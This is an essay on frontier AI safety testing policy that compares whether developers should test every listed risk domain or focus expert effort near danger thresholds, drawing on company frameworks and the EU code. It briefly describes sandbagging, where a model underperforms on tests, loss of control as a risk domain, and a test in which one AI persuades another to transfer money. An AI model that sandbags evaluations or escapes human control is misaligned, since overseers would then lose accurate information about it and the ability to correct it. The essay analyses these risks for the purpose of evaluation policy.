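# Testing every AI risk domain or only those near a danger threshold

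## Risk domains, thresholds and the two kinds of test

Before releasing a powerful AI model, the large developers test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping a person with little training make a biological weapon or breaking into a company's network without human direction. Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have each published a document, usually called a frontier safety framework, that lists the dangers the company looks for and what it will do if a model has the ability in question.

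Some of this testing can be automated, with a computer putting several hundred questions to a model overnight and marking the answers. The rest requires experts such as microbiologists and professional hackers, few of whom also know how to get good work out of a language model. Someone therefore has to decide whether to give each model at least a minimum test in every risk domain or to concentrate on the domains where it seems close to a danger threshold.

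A risk domain is an area in which a model's abilities or behaviour could contribute to severe harm. Examples include cyberattacks and loss of control, which means that people can no longer direct, modify or shut down an AI system. A threshold is a level of capability within a domain, fixed in advance, at which a developer or a rule calls for stronger safeguards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds per domain, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High when it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do so by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI has committed not to release such a model without adequate safeguards. To reach Critical, a model would have to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many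 well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks given only a goal. At that level, safeguards must also be in place during development. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, OpenAI put a model at Critical in cybersecurity for the first time. Cybersecurity is therefore no longer a remote domain for OpenAI, meaning one in which testers believe the model is far below the threshold.

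A threshold of this sort describes what could happen in the world, and no test measures that directly. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, sets its cyber threshold at the point where a model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to produce "additional expected harm at severe scale". Someone therefore has to judge whether a test score means the threshold has been reached, and tests that take less effort to run leave more to that judgement.

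### Four companies, five lists

The lists overlap less than one might expect. Besides the two frameworks above, the table covers Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document OpenAI wrote to meet Californian and European law. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Framework | Domains with thresholds | Named, but without a working threshold |
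|---|---|---|
| Google, version 3.1 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation (exploratory); machine-learning research and misalignment | None |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Long-range autonomy; sandbagging; autonomous replication; undermining safeguards; nuclear and radiological |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control | Harmful manipulation |
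| Meta, version 2 | Chemical and biological; cybersecurity; loss of control | Further outcomes still under study |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Chemical and biological weapons (one threshold for known weapons, one for novel ones); misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | None |

If a regulator told each company to test "every listed domain" without specifying a list, the required tests would depend on each company's own list. Google would have to test for cyber, manipulation and nuclear weapons risks. Meta would not have to test for nuclear weapons risks, and Anthropic would not have to test for any of the three, although its policy says that separate documents cover legal duties that go further.

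OpenAI's answer would depend on which of its documents the regulator meant. The company dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in April 2025 because it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm, which is death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Manipulation returned thirteen months later in the second document, which sets a far lower bar of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. That document's four categories match the four risks that the EU's code of practice makes mandatory, but it has no usable risk tiers for manipulation. OpenAI thinks that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than tests before release. A rule requiring tests in every domain would therefore cover manipulation even though OpenAI has no threshold for it that a test could show a model had crossed.

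Domains also differ in how much they cover. Meta's cybersecurity domain includes three outcomes: attacks on defended networks, automated discovery of unknown flaws in popular software, and fraud on an industrial scale. A single cybersecurity test could leave two of them untested. OpenAI and Anthropic set a separate threshold for AI research done by AI, while Meta treats it as one of several abilities that could lead to loss of control.

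A company may leave a domain off its list for reasons other than thinking the danger is small. OpenAI tracks a domain only if it meets five criteria, including that the capability can be measured. Nuclear risk fails partly for this reason, because much of the relevant knowledge is classified and outsiders cannot study it fully. Companies therefore already decide where testing effort goes when they draw up the list, before any argument about minimum tests.

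Developers also change these lists. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework after Astra came near the Critical cyber threshold. In April, Google added Tracked Capability Levels, which sit below its main thresholds and cover significant harm that falls short of severe. If a policy sends experts to domains near a threshold, lower thresholds mean that more domains qualify, and sooner.

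### One domain, tested twice

A light test is cheap and mostly automated, so a developer can repeat it on every model. An expert test needs scarce specialists. OpenAI makes nearly the same distinction between "Scalable Evaluations" and "Deep Dives". Meta's framework gives the fullest worked example, in cybersecurity.

Meta's light cyber test is a set of "capture the flag" exercises. In each one, the model has to exploit a security flaw to read a hidden string of text, the flag. The simple exercises have one target, minimal defences and a solution of a few steps. Specialists wrote them, often for human competitions, but an engineer can run them and a program can check the answers. The model works without hints and gets ten independent attempts at each exercise. The score, pass@10, is the probability that at least one of the ten attempts succeeds. If the model scores below 75% in every category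 of exercise, Meta rates its risk "moderate or lower" and requires no further cyber testing of this kind for the planned release. A higher score leads to harder tests.

Allowing ten attempts makes the test sensitive. If a model solves an exercise with probability *p* on a single attempt, its chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − (1 − *p*)^10, which reaches 0.75 when *p* is about 0.13. So if the exercises were all equally hard, a model that failed 87% of its attempts would still trigger an alarm. Meta deliberately accepts false alarms because it wants its first tests to establish that a risk is absent.

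A low score is therefore useful evidence, because a model that cannot break into one weakly defended machine in ten tries will probably not take over a defended network. A high score is much harder to interpret. The exercises leave out most of what makes a real attack difficult, and a model may have seen solutions to old competition problems in training, since they are often on the web. OpenAI says more generally in its second framework that some tests can help to rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but "passing them does not establish that the threshold has actually been reached".

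In the demanding test, the model faces a network like a company's, with several machines and the standard defences running. It has to get in, gain higher privileges, move from machine to machine and reach a set objective without being detected. Meta's example of its bar for "high" risk is one complete success within ten attempts, with no alert from the defences. For finding unknown flaws, the equivalent is working code that exploits a critical flaw in popular software. A flaw is critical if exploiting it could plausibly lead to widespread casualties or significant financial loss.

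A program can score parts of this, but specialists have to build a realistic network, give the model suitable tools, read the records of its attempts and decide whether a flaw it found is as serious as it looks. Meta may go on to expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe the model themselves for dangerous help, or to an uplift trial, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model. Meta's network scenario concerns attacks at significantly less cost or time than would be feasible without frontier AI. An uplift trial addresses that difference more directly than a score on a set of exercises, because it compares people who have the model with people who don't.

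Meta promises to record the time and resources spent in a preparedness report for each major release. As a rough guide, a light run takes hours or a few days of computing once the exercises exist. An expert test takes weeks, and an uplift trial can take months if it has to recruit participants or use a laboratory.

If the model gets through the network undetected, that shows it can do so, at least on networks like that one. A failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because it shows only that these specialists, with the tools and time they had, did not see the model succeed. A failure also isn't evidence about fraud, which is in the same domain on Meta's list and needs its own test.

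### Elicitation

Both kinds of test depend on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. Even allowing more attempts can raise the same model's score. A model that solves an exercise once in twenty tries scores 5% when allowed one attempt and about 40% when allowed ten. Other methods take more work. Meta may retrain the model on relevant material, or train a version that does not refuse harmful requests. For tasks the model carries out by itself, Meta supplies software that lets it use tools, allows it a generous amount of text to work with, and has staff read the records for failures that somebody could easily fix. If Meta plans to publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), outsiders could retrain it, so the testers must also try further training in the domain.

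Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026) still includes an admission from October 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as best-of-N (taking the best of several answers) and prompting the model to reason step by step. The company thought the risk of having substantially underestimated the model's capabilities was low. It also doubled the interval between rounds of testing from three months to six, accepting fewer tests to avoid rushed elicitation.

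No amount of elicitation is guaranteed to reveal everything a model can do. OpenAI treats any single round as a lower bound on what users may later get out of the model, because tools and techniques keep improving after the test. A model may also sandbag, performing worse in a test than it would in real use. A light test is more exposed to both problems, if only because nobody may be looking closely at how the model failed. The reliability of a developer's claim that a model is far below a threshold therefore depends on how hard the developer tried to get a higher score.

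### Which models, which domains, how deeply

"We test our models for severe risks" can answer three different questions, and arguments about coverage often slide from one to another.

Companies differ in which models they test. Google carries out a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, and repeats it for a later version only if that version has gained enough ability to undermine the earlier case for the model's safety. OpenAI's rules cover every frontier model it plans to release, but they cover an incremental update only if its abilities have jumped unexpectedly. Anthropic publishes general Risk Reports every three to six months, and adds further analyses when it releases a significantly more capable model.

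Companies also differ in which domains they test on a given model. Before release, OpenAI runs its whole suite of automated tests on every model that its Preparedness Framework covers. Meta says it has no fixed set of evaluations for every model, and gives the example of testing for cyber risk once a model has shown a certain standard of coding. Both companies could truthfully say that they assess all their frontier models, though Meta might not have run cyber tests on a model that is weak at coding.

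Tests also differ in depth. A question set that runs overnight and a laboratory study with human participants both count as testing for biological risk, so a table with a tick for every domain doesn't show how thoroughly each one was tested.

For a given set of models, the dispute is about which domains to test and how thoroughly. Minimum coverage means doing a fixed amount of testing on each model in every listed domain, however remote the danger seems. Concentration means doing expert testing only in the domains where a threshold looks close.

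The minimum for each domain may consist of light tests alone, or it may include some expert time, say two days from a specialist. With light tests alone, a developer could adopt both policies at once, running the automated suite in every domain and sending specialists where they seem most needed. If the minimum includes expert time, a specialist who spends two days on a domain far from its danger threshold has two fewer days for a domain near one.

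## The case for testing every listed domain on every model

A specialist who spends two days testing a domain far from the danger threshold will probably find nothing, so the time needs justifying. There are four arguments for spending it. They rest on different assumptions, so a reader can reject one and still accept the others.

### A record that others can use

Suppose a developer tests a model in March for help with making nerve agents and finds it far below the threshold, then tests its successor in September and finds it close to the threshold. The two results show roughly when the ability appeared, and that the March model probably lacks it. If the developer had skipped the March test, nobody would know whether the March model, by then on sale for six months, had the same ability until someone went back and tested it.

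Surveillance value is the gain from checking a domain routinely even when the check usually finds nothing. The developer gains least from the March result, because it expected that outcome. A regulator and a company building a product on the model gain more, because until then they had only the developer's word to rely on.

How much a negative result should lower the estimated risk depends on how often the test catches models that have crossed the threshold. Suppose outsiders think there is a 2% chance that a model has crossed it, and the test gives a false alarm on 20% of models below it. If the test catches 90% of models above the threshold, a negative result lowers the chance from 2% to about 0.25%. If it catches half, the chance falls to about 1.3%. If models above the threshold test negative as often as models below it, the chance stays at 2%, no matter how many negative results the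 developer has.

So the argument assumes a sensitive test and notes good enough for an outsider to judge its sensitivity. It also assumes that others can see the record. The EU's code of practice (its safety chapter is online in full as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*) requires signatories to send their results to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for general-purpose AI. They normally update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, and they keep a description of the tests and results for at least ten years after release. But CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers need to publish only summaries, and only under limited conditions. The record is therefore useful mainly to the regulator.

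### Trends and surprises

A score of 30% is more worrying if the last two models scored 10% and 20% than if every model for two years has scored 30%. A developer that starts testing a domain only when it looks close to a danger threshold has no earlier scores to compare. It can rerun the test on old models if it has kept them, but it has to think of doing so, and by then the threshold may be near.

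A developer that concentrates its experts on the domains near a threshold also needs this information, because without some testing in every domain it is largely guessing which ones are near. Signatories of the EU code must also estimate, for each risk with defined tiers, when they will have a model beyond the highest tier their models have reached so far. A series of past scores gives them a basis for this estimate. All of this assumes that the developer keeps its tests and elicitation comparable from model to model, and that scores rise fairly steadily with the relevant ability.

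The argument from surprise starts from the opposite assumption. If an ability can jump between one model and the next, a domain that everyone sincerely believed to be remote may have crossed its threshold by the day of release, and only a test on that model would reveal it. Even a small chance of this can justify a test. Let *L* be the loss from a disaster, *p* the chance that releasing the model untested leads to it, *s* the share of such cases in which a test would give warning and the developer would act on it, and *c* the cost of the test. The test is worth running when

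*p* × *s* × *L* > *c*

If *L* is $100 billion, somewhat below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, *s* is one half and *p* is one in 100,000, then the left side is $500,000. A developer could then be 99.999% sure that nothing will go wrong and still have good reason to spend several hundred thousand dollars checking.

The calculation is easy to misuse because nobody knows *p* for a remote domain to within a factor of ten, or perhaps even a thousand. It also measures the test's cost in dollars, although specialist time may be scarcer, and a specialist's week could go to a domain where *p* is far higher. The argument is strongest for automated tests, which need little specialist time. It still assumes that jumps happen, that a modest test would detect one, and that the jump falls in a listed domain.

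The argument from trend-tracking is strongest where progress is smooth, and the argument from surprise is strongest where it isn't, so both can't apply at full strength in the same domain. Supporters of minimum coverage can fairly reply that no one knows in advance which domains will progress smoothly, and that the same test is useful either way.

### Who decides that a domain is remote

Nearly all of *L* falls on other people, while *c* falls on the developer. If the test finds something, the developer may also have to add safeguards or delay a release. Yet under a policy of concentration, the developer usually decides whether a domain is remote. Even a developer acting in good faith can get this wrong, because people tend to find an answer to an uncertain question reasonable when they stand to gain from it. A rule requiring the test regardless removes that decision from the developer.

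Published frameworks give some idea of how companies use this freedom. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers scored each framework on each criterion from 0% (not mentioned) to 100% (exemplary), and two others reviewed the scores. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

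Only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 scored above 10% on the criterion of explaining why a risk domain was left out. Most of the others gave no explanation. Cohere said it left out nuclear, radiological and autonomy risks because studies of them were methodologically immature. That may well be true, but it means not looking for a risk because it is poorly understood.

These scores are based on documents, and as Stelling and her co-authors acknowledge, a company may do more or less than it promises in public. They also scored whether a commitment was present, without judging how good it was. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades developers on safety, found that five large American developers had since published fuller frameworks, though these sometimes still lacked numerical thresholds and independent audits.

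Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the index's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development when a threshold was near. A company that can revise that promise can also revise its view of which domains are near a threshold. It can also revise a testing minimum it wrote for itself, so the argument favours a minimum that someone else sets and enforces.

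Developers also have some incentive to test broadly. The Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment in the same index, partly because OpenAI runs a broader set of tests. But a better grade probably matters less to a developer than an earlier release date.

The argument about discretion assumes that an outsider draws up the list and can check compliance. It also assumes that a developer who can no longer choose the domains isn't free to choose easy tests instead.

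### How the EU code makes four domains compulsory

The EU code is the fullest official statement of the case for minimum coverage. Independent experts wrote it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signing is voluntary, but the duties in the EU's AI Act are mandatory, and developers can follow the code as a recognised way to show they meet them. A company that opts out of a chapter has to show compliance some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have signed, among others. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

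The safety chapter covers only the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the experts who led the drafting had five to fifteen companies in mind.

1. **Identifying risks.** Under Measure 2.1, the developer compiles possible risks from five broad types: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It analyses them and decides which its model poses. Then, under point (2), it adds "the specified systemic risks in Appendix 1.4". Its own judgement plays no part in that addition.
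2. **The four specified risks.** Appendix 1.4 names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.
3. **Testing.** The developer must analyse every risk it has identified, whichever route put it there. Measure 3.2 requires it to run model evaluations that are at least state of the art, using methods suited to the model and the risk. They can include question sets, scored tasks, red-teaming and uplift trials.
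4. **Setting tiers.** Measure 4.1 requires measurable tiers of risk based on what the model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. For other risks a developer may use a different kind of criterion if tiers don't suit. For the four specified risks it may not.

Even a developer that is certain its model could not manipulate anyone must therefore test it for manipulation and define a level at which manipulation would become a concern. OpenAI signed the code, but its lack of usable tiers for manipulation is hard to reconcile with Measure 4.1. This suggests that a rule can more easily determine which domains a company addresses than how seriously it addresses them.

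Measure 3.2 also requires open-ended testing, in which testers explore the model without a fixed set of questions, looking for "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". This fits the argument from surprise, since a fixed set covers only what its writers thought to ask. An overnight run of automated questions is unlikely to satisfy the rule, because someone has to follow up odd results, and in most of these domains that person needs to know the field.

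The reasoning appears in one of the code's recitals, the introductory statements that guide how people read it. Signatories recognise the importance of the precautionary principle, "particularly for systemic risks" where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment. Under the recital, limited evidence is therefore a reason to keep considering a risk. This conflicts with Cohere's reason for leaving domains out, and with OpenAI's practice of tracking a domain under its Preparedness Framework only if the capability can be measured. The recital also says developers should consider where research and adoption are heading when they identify risks, so the weakness of today's model is not enough to rule a risk out.

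Recitals create no duties of their own, and another recital supports the opposing case by stating that a developer's scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk. The code also relaxes some duties for a model no more dangerous than one already assessed. The depth of work on each of the four listed domains can therefore vary, although the list itself is fixed.

CSET notes that developers still decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, although they must do so in advance. It nevertheless judges that the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice, citing a finding that fewer than half of the firms in one review reported substantive testing for large-scale dangers such as bioterrorism.

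### Risks on nobody's list

Commitments to identify unknown risks are among the companies' lowest-scoring areas in the framework study. Stelling and colleagues gave nine of the twelve companies 0% for these commitments and the other three no more than 10%, the mark for barely acknowledging an idea. Amazon and G42 indicate that red-teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA mentions that it may test for "emerging risks", but none of them describes a process for finding such risks. OpenAI previously had one in an early version of its Preparedness Framework, which provided for a team to identify new categories of risk and described the existing ones as almost certainly incomplete.

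Companies did a little better on a separate criterion, watching for new kinds of risk after release. Meta and Cohere each scored 50%, Meta because it holds periodic workshops where experts think through new threats. But nine of the twelve companies scored 10% or less.

A minimum test in every listed domain would not fix this. A developer could test all four EU domains very well and still score 0% for unknown risks, because every test would be for a risk already on the list. This limits the argument from surprise. Minimum coverage can catch an unexpected jump in cyber ability, but not a serious danger of a kind that no one has written down. A full set of clean results may also make people think that testers have looked everywhere.

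Concentrating tests on domains near a danger threshold leaves the same gap, and probably a wider one, because experts then look closely at fewer domains. The gap is therefore no reason to prefer concentration, but it does mean that supporters of minimum coverage need something besides the minimum.

The EU code has two such additions. Open-ended testing for cyber risk may reveal a different kind of risk, though testers hired for their knowledge of network attacks may not recognise it. The search across five broad types of risk under Measure 2.1 is more promising. Its examples range from major accidents to public mental health and concentrations of power, and developers must take into account incidents, near misses and any relevant information that the AI Office passes on, so outsiders can bring a new danger to a developer's attention. The developer still decides whether its model poses that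 danger, so it has the discretion over unlisted risks that the fixed list removes for listed ones.

### Meeting the minimum with weak tests

A developer that considers the danger in a domain remote has little reason to test it thoroughly. If a rule requires a test, the developer can choose a quick one, make little effort to draw out the model's ability, and file the low score. This may be worse than no test, because outsiders who would have treated the domain as unexamined now treat it as clear. In the earlier example, they would believe that the chance of danger had fallen to 0.25% when it was still 2%.

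The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gives some support to this worry. More companies were running evaluations than in the previous edition, but the evaluations were narrow in scope and had weak validity, and the external reviews were far from independent.

xAI's framework of August 2025 shows how a test can look rigorous and reveal little. For biological and chemical risk, xAI's threshold was that the model should answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions. For loss of control, the model should be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public test of honesty. Both are exact numbers. But the Future of Life Institute's *EU AI Code of Practice Safety and Security*, a comparison of developers' thresholds, found that neither was tied to a particular threat or to particular safeguards. The biology test also measures how often the model declines to answer. A model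 that knew how to make a pathogen and reliably refused to explain would pass, and could become dangerous as soon as somebody found a way round the refusals.

Supporters of minimum coverage reply that a rule can set quality standards for tests as well as require them. Appendix 3 of the EU code is an attempt to do this, and it addresses most of the obvious ways to cheat.

| Way to weaken a test | What signatories must do | Can the AI Office check? |
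|---|---|---|
| Test a version trained to refuse | Give testers the version with the fewest safeguards | Yes, the developer must report what access testers had |
| Make little effort at elicitation | At least match what the likely misusers could get out of the model | Partly, from the description of methods |
| Use staff who don't know the field | Combine technical skill with knowledge of the domain, such as a relevant PhD or three years' work | Yes |
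| Rush | Allow adequate time; at least 20 business days suits most risks and methods | Yes |
| Ignore bugs and refusals that lower the score | Provide engineers to inspect the results | Partly, from at least five random samples per relevant test |
| Choose tasks unlike the real danger | Show that results carry over to the world outside the test | Only by expert judgement |

This is a good answer to the crudest box-ticking. A developer would find it hard to pass off a rushed set of questions as a proper evaluation if the model refused to answer them, because the samples of its answers would show the refusals. The answer is weaker for the last row, which matters most, because judging whether a manipulation test is evidence about real manipulation requires knowledge of the subject, while any official can count days and read a CV. "State of the art" is also a low bar in any domain where the best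 available test is poor.

Each requirement also adds to the burden. Twenty business days in each of four domains comes to eighty per model, though separate teams can work at the same time. The code requires qualified outside evaluators in most cases, and its drafters evidently expected them to be hard to find. A developer may go ahead without one if it searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable, as long as it allows for the extra uncertainty.

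An automated minimum avoids most of this expense, but outsiders have less reason to trust the record it produces. Meeting Appendix 3 would make that record much better, but it takes up the time of specialists, who are scarce.

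## The case for concentrating expert effort near thresholds

A developer tests a model to inform decisions such as whether to release it, who may use it and which safeguards it needs. If the developer would do the same thing whatever the result, the test makes nobody safer. Supporters of concentrating expert effort therefore want specialists to work where their findings could change a decision, which is mostly where a model may be close to a danger threshold.

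In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) advise test designers to start from the decision a test will inform and work backwards. In their example, an official must decide whether to allow the release of an AI system that might help software developers attack the critical infrastructure they work for. If the official's territory has no nuclear plants, the tests don't need a nuclear scenario. Insiders already know their target, so the model's skill at researching a target from outside hardly matters either. It is more useful to test whether the model can help someone move undetected between machines inside the network.

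### What a test is worth

The same idea can be written as a formula:

value of a test = *q* × *B* − *c*

Here *q* is the chance that the result changes the decision, *B* is the expected loss that the change avoids, and *c* is the cost of the test. This is the earlier condition for checking against surprises, rewritten to make the decision explicit.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the domain matters. Suppose that releasing a model above a threshold without extra safeguards carries a 1% chance of a $100 billion disaster, so *B* is $1 billion. An expert test costs $2 million and catches 80% of models above the threshold, and the developer always acts on an alarm.

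| | Near domain | Remote domain |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is above the threshold | 30% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance that the test changes the decision (*q*) | 24% | 0.008% |
| Expected loss avoided (*q* × *B*) | $240 million | $80,000 |
| Value after paying for the test | $238 million | −$1.92 million |

In the remote domain, the expert test costs 25 times what it is expected to save. A $5,000 automated test would still be worth running there even if it caught only half of dangerous models, because it would reduce expected losses by $50,000. Under the formula, expert tests in remote domains are therefore much harder to justify than light tests.

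Supporters of minimum coverage can object that nobody can reliably tell a chance of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 400, and at 1 in 400 the expert test in the remote domain would pay for itself. But even then, the test in the near domain would avoid 120 times as much expected loss. If one team can do only one of the two tests, the developer can choose the near domain without an accurate estimate for the remote one.

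The formula also leaves out false alarms, which can change a decision for the worse. Gekker and her co-authors warn that an overly strict test can lead to needless restrictions and erode the trust evaluators will need when a real danger appears. Remote domains are especially prone to this. If the expert test above gave a false alarm on 5% of safe models, only about one in 600 alarms in the remote domain would be genuine.

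A test is most valuable where the answer is uncertain, which isn't always where the model is most dangerous. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. Once a developer has done that and added the safeguards, another test of the same ability can only show that the safeguards were unnecessary, so specialists might do more good by trying to break the safeguards.

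In August 2026, a few days of internal cyber tests on Astra, together with expert assessments, led OpenAI to conclude that it could not rule out Critical ability (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Safeguards at that level must start during development, so the finding directly affected what OpenAI had to do next.

### Where scarce experts make a difference

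The invented example prices each test in dollars, but money can't quickly produce more people who understand both pathogens and language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes comprehensive studies of how AI affects actual weapons development as rare and expensive, with legal and ethical limits on what researchers may try. It also finds that chemical risks have received less attention than biological ones, so testers already neglect some of the listed domains.

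The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, reaches a similar conclusion about uplift trials in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). It calls them "extremely resource intensive" and doubts that they are feasible, or even informative, for every model. It suggests running them periodically to study the overall risk from AI, then applying the findings to representative models. It estimates that automated comparisons between models take days. Testing whether a model approaching a threshold removes a specific obstacle to an attack takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if the first results need following up.

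Regulators also need experts to read the results. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute publishes with the EU code, the experts who led the drafting called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They described the market for such people willing to work in government as "extremely tight". Four detailed reports on each model would take up much of a small unit's time, even if three of them contained no significant findings.

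How much does extra effort near a threshold improve the chance of noticing that a model has crossed it? Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, built a theoretical model of this. They place dangers on a single scale of severity and give the tests a sensitivity, *r*(*y*), at each level *y*. If the threshold is at *y*\* and the AI model has reached *y*ₜ, the chance that the tests reveal the crossing is

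1 − exp(−∫ *r*(*y*) d*y*), with the integral running from *y*\* to *y*ₜ

If the sensitivity is a constant *k* and the model is a distance *d* past the threshold, this simplifies to 1 − e^(−*kd*). When a model is half a unit past the threshold, testers have a 39% chance of noticing at a sensitivity of 1, 78% at 3, and 95% at 6.

Extra effort therefore helps a lot at first and less later, which is a reason to concentrate experts but not to keep adding them to one domain indefinitely. Bova and colleagues advise balancing tests at the current frontier of ability with tests for more severe dangers, because the latter limit how long a crossing can go unnoticed. Their scale has only one dimension, so it is more useful for choosing tests within a domain than for choosing between domains.

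### When a light test reassures too much

A developer can file a weak test to satisfy a rule, but even a light test run in good faith can mislead. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that today's tests generally can't show that a model lacks a particular dangerous ability or tendency. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that evaluation results alone cannot express risk. They are evidence about what a model can do, but risk also depends on how likely and how severe the harm would be.

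On this view, a report that marks four domains as tested and clear may be worse than one that marks two as thoroughly tested and two as not assessed.

This is a fair criticism of how people read test results, but it doesn't show that developers should run fewer tests. A developer could publish the light test's result and state how often such a test would miss a dangerous model. The criticism also weakens the case for concentrating effort near thresholds, because if light tests can't rule anything out, a developer can't use them to show that a domain is far from its threshold.

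Some light tests are more informative than that general verdict suggests, because they make the task artificially easy. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) discusses HonestCyberEval, which tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. Testers plant the flaws and show the model the relevant sections of code. A clear failure is therefore stronger evidence than a success, as with Meta's simple capture-the-flag exercises.

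### Proportionality

Supporters of concentration can also cite European law. The EU code requires work on all four specified risks, but recital (c) calls for proportionate scrutiny, particularly in the detail of documents and reports. Under the same recital, developers need not repeat an assessment that is still appropriate. Recital (a) goes further, recognising that developers will often need state-of-the-art methods "unless systemic risk can be conclusively ruled out" with less advanced ones. A model that fails an easy test clearly enough might meet that condition, though "conclusively" sets a high bar.

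Mougan and colleagues explain what proportionality, the EU law requirement that a measure be suitable, necessary and balanced, would mean for tests. Several of them work at the AI Office but write in a personal capacity.

A suitable test tells the regulator something useful about the risk. It should be realistic, sensitive to changes in ability, specific to the danger and scientifically rigorous. A test is necessary if a less burdensome one couldn't provide the same information. It is balanced if its burden doesn't clearly outweigh what people learn from it. That burden includes money, computing and staff time, and intrusions such as access to sensitive parts of the model.

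Proportionality counts against some light tests as well as some expert ones. An uplift trial on a very weak model would probably fail the second requirement, because a set of easy questions could be enough. A persuasion quiz that reveals nothing about real manipulation would fail the first, however little effort it took.

Two other cyber tests take more effort. BountyBench reproduces more of the conditions that security experts work in, but testers have to set up several systems. CyberGym covers more flaws and gives more reliable statistics, but seems to cost the most. Mougan and colleagues suggest that a regulator might require only HonestCyberEval unless there are signs of higher risk.

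They also address the conflict with the precautionary principle, which the code recognises in recital (g). They give considerable weight to continuing with more demanding tests until evaluators are confident enough in their estimate of the risk. A developer can therefore use a light test for a domain in which a model is clearly weak, but not for a domain that nobody understands, even if there is no particular sign of danger. They acknowledge that no established method yet exists for weighing information against burden, so the principle leaves a lot to the regulator's judgement.

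### A two-tier proposal for Europe

Vanschoren (2025) makes a more concrete proposal in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, which considers how regulators might identify the general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk and therefore have extra duties under the AI Act. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published the paper, but it presents the opinion of an outside expert, not the Commission's position.

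In the first tier, every general-purpose model undergoes fairly cheap tests of general ability and quick checks for harmful manipulation and loss of control, perhaps in chats with simulated users. A model that scores below a minimum level of general ability and shows no warning signs of either risk is generally exempt from further extensive safety testing, unless its developer designed it for, or deploys it in, a highly sensitive area.

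The second tier is for models that score above the minimum and for those intended for high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis or critical infrastructure, even if their general scores are low. These models get more rigorous tests of specific dangers, including cyberattack and CBRN weapons. A group of experts from several disciplines would set the minimum score and decide what counts as a red flag.

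One reason to check every model for manipulation and loss of control is that general ability tests mostly measure what a model can do, which Vanschoren distinguishes from what it tends to do. A model with mediocre mathematics scores might still deceive its users. Quick checks of its behaviour could reveal this, though Vanschoren considers testing for both risks to be at an early stage. In one of the manipulation tests the study mentions, one AI tries to persuade another to transfer money, which is quite different from manipulating the public.

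Vanschoren also warns that the general scores in the first tier can miss specific dangers. A model below the frontier could still help with a cyber or nuclear attack, and a test of general reasoning might not reveal that a model can work out how to make a dangerous biological agent. The first tier doesn't test biological knowledge separately, so a model with low general scores but unusual knowledge of biology could pass through it. The exception for sensitive areas would catch such a model only if someone had identified its purpose or use.

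The proposal sorts models rather than domains, so it supports concentration less than it first appears to. A small developer with a weak model would save a lot of work. A leading developer's model would almost certainly exceed the minimum and go on to the second tier, where Vanschoren doesn't propose skipping dangers that seem remote.

### Why developers test some areas less

Developers often narrow their testing for reasons that have little to do with thresholds. OpenAI, for example, prefers monitoring after release for many manipulation risks, such as influence operations. The company says it is still in the early stages of developing a way to assess manipulation, although it estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks in its Frontier Governance Framework. Monitoring is reasonable for a campaign that uses hundreds of accounts, since each request might look like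 ordinary advertising and only the pattern across requests would reveal the campaign.

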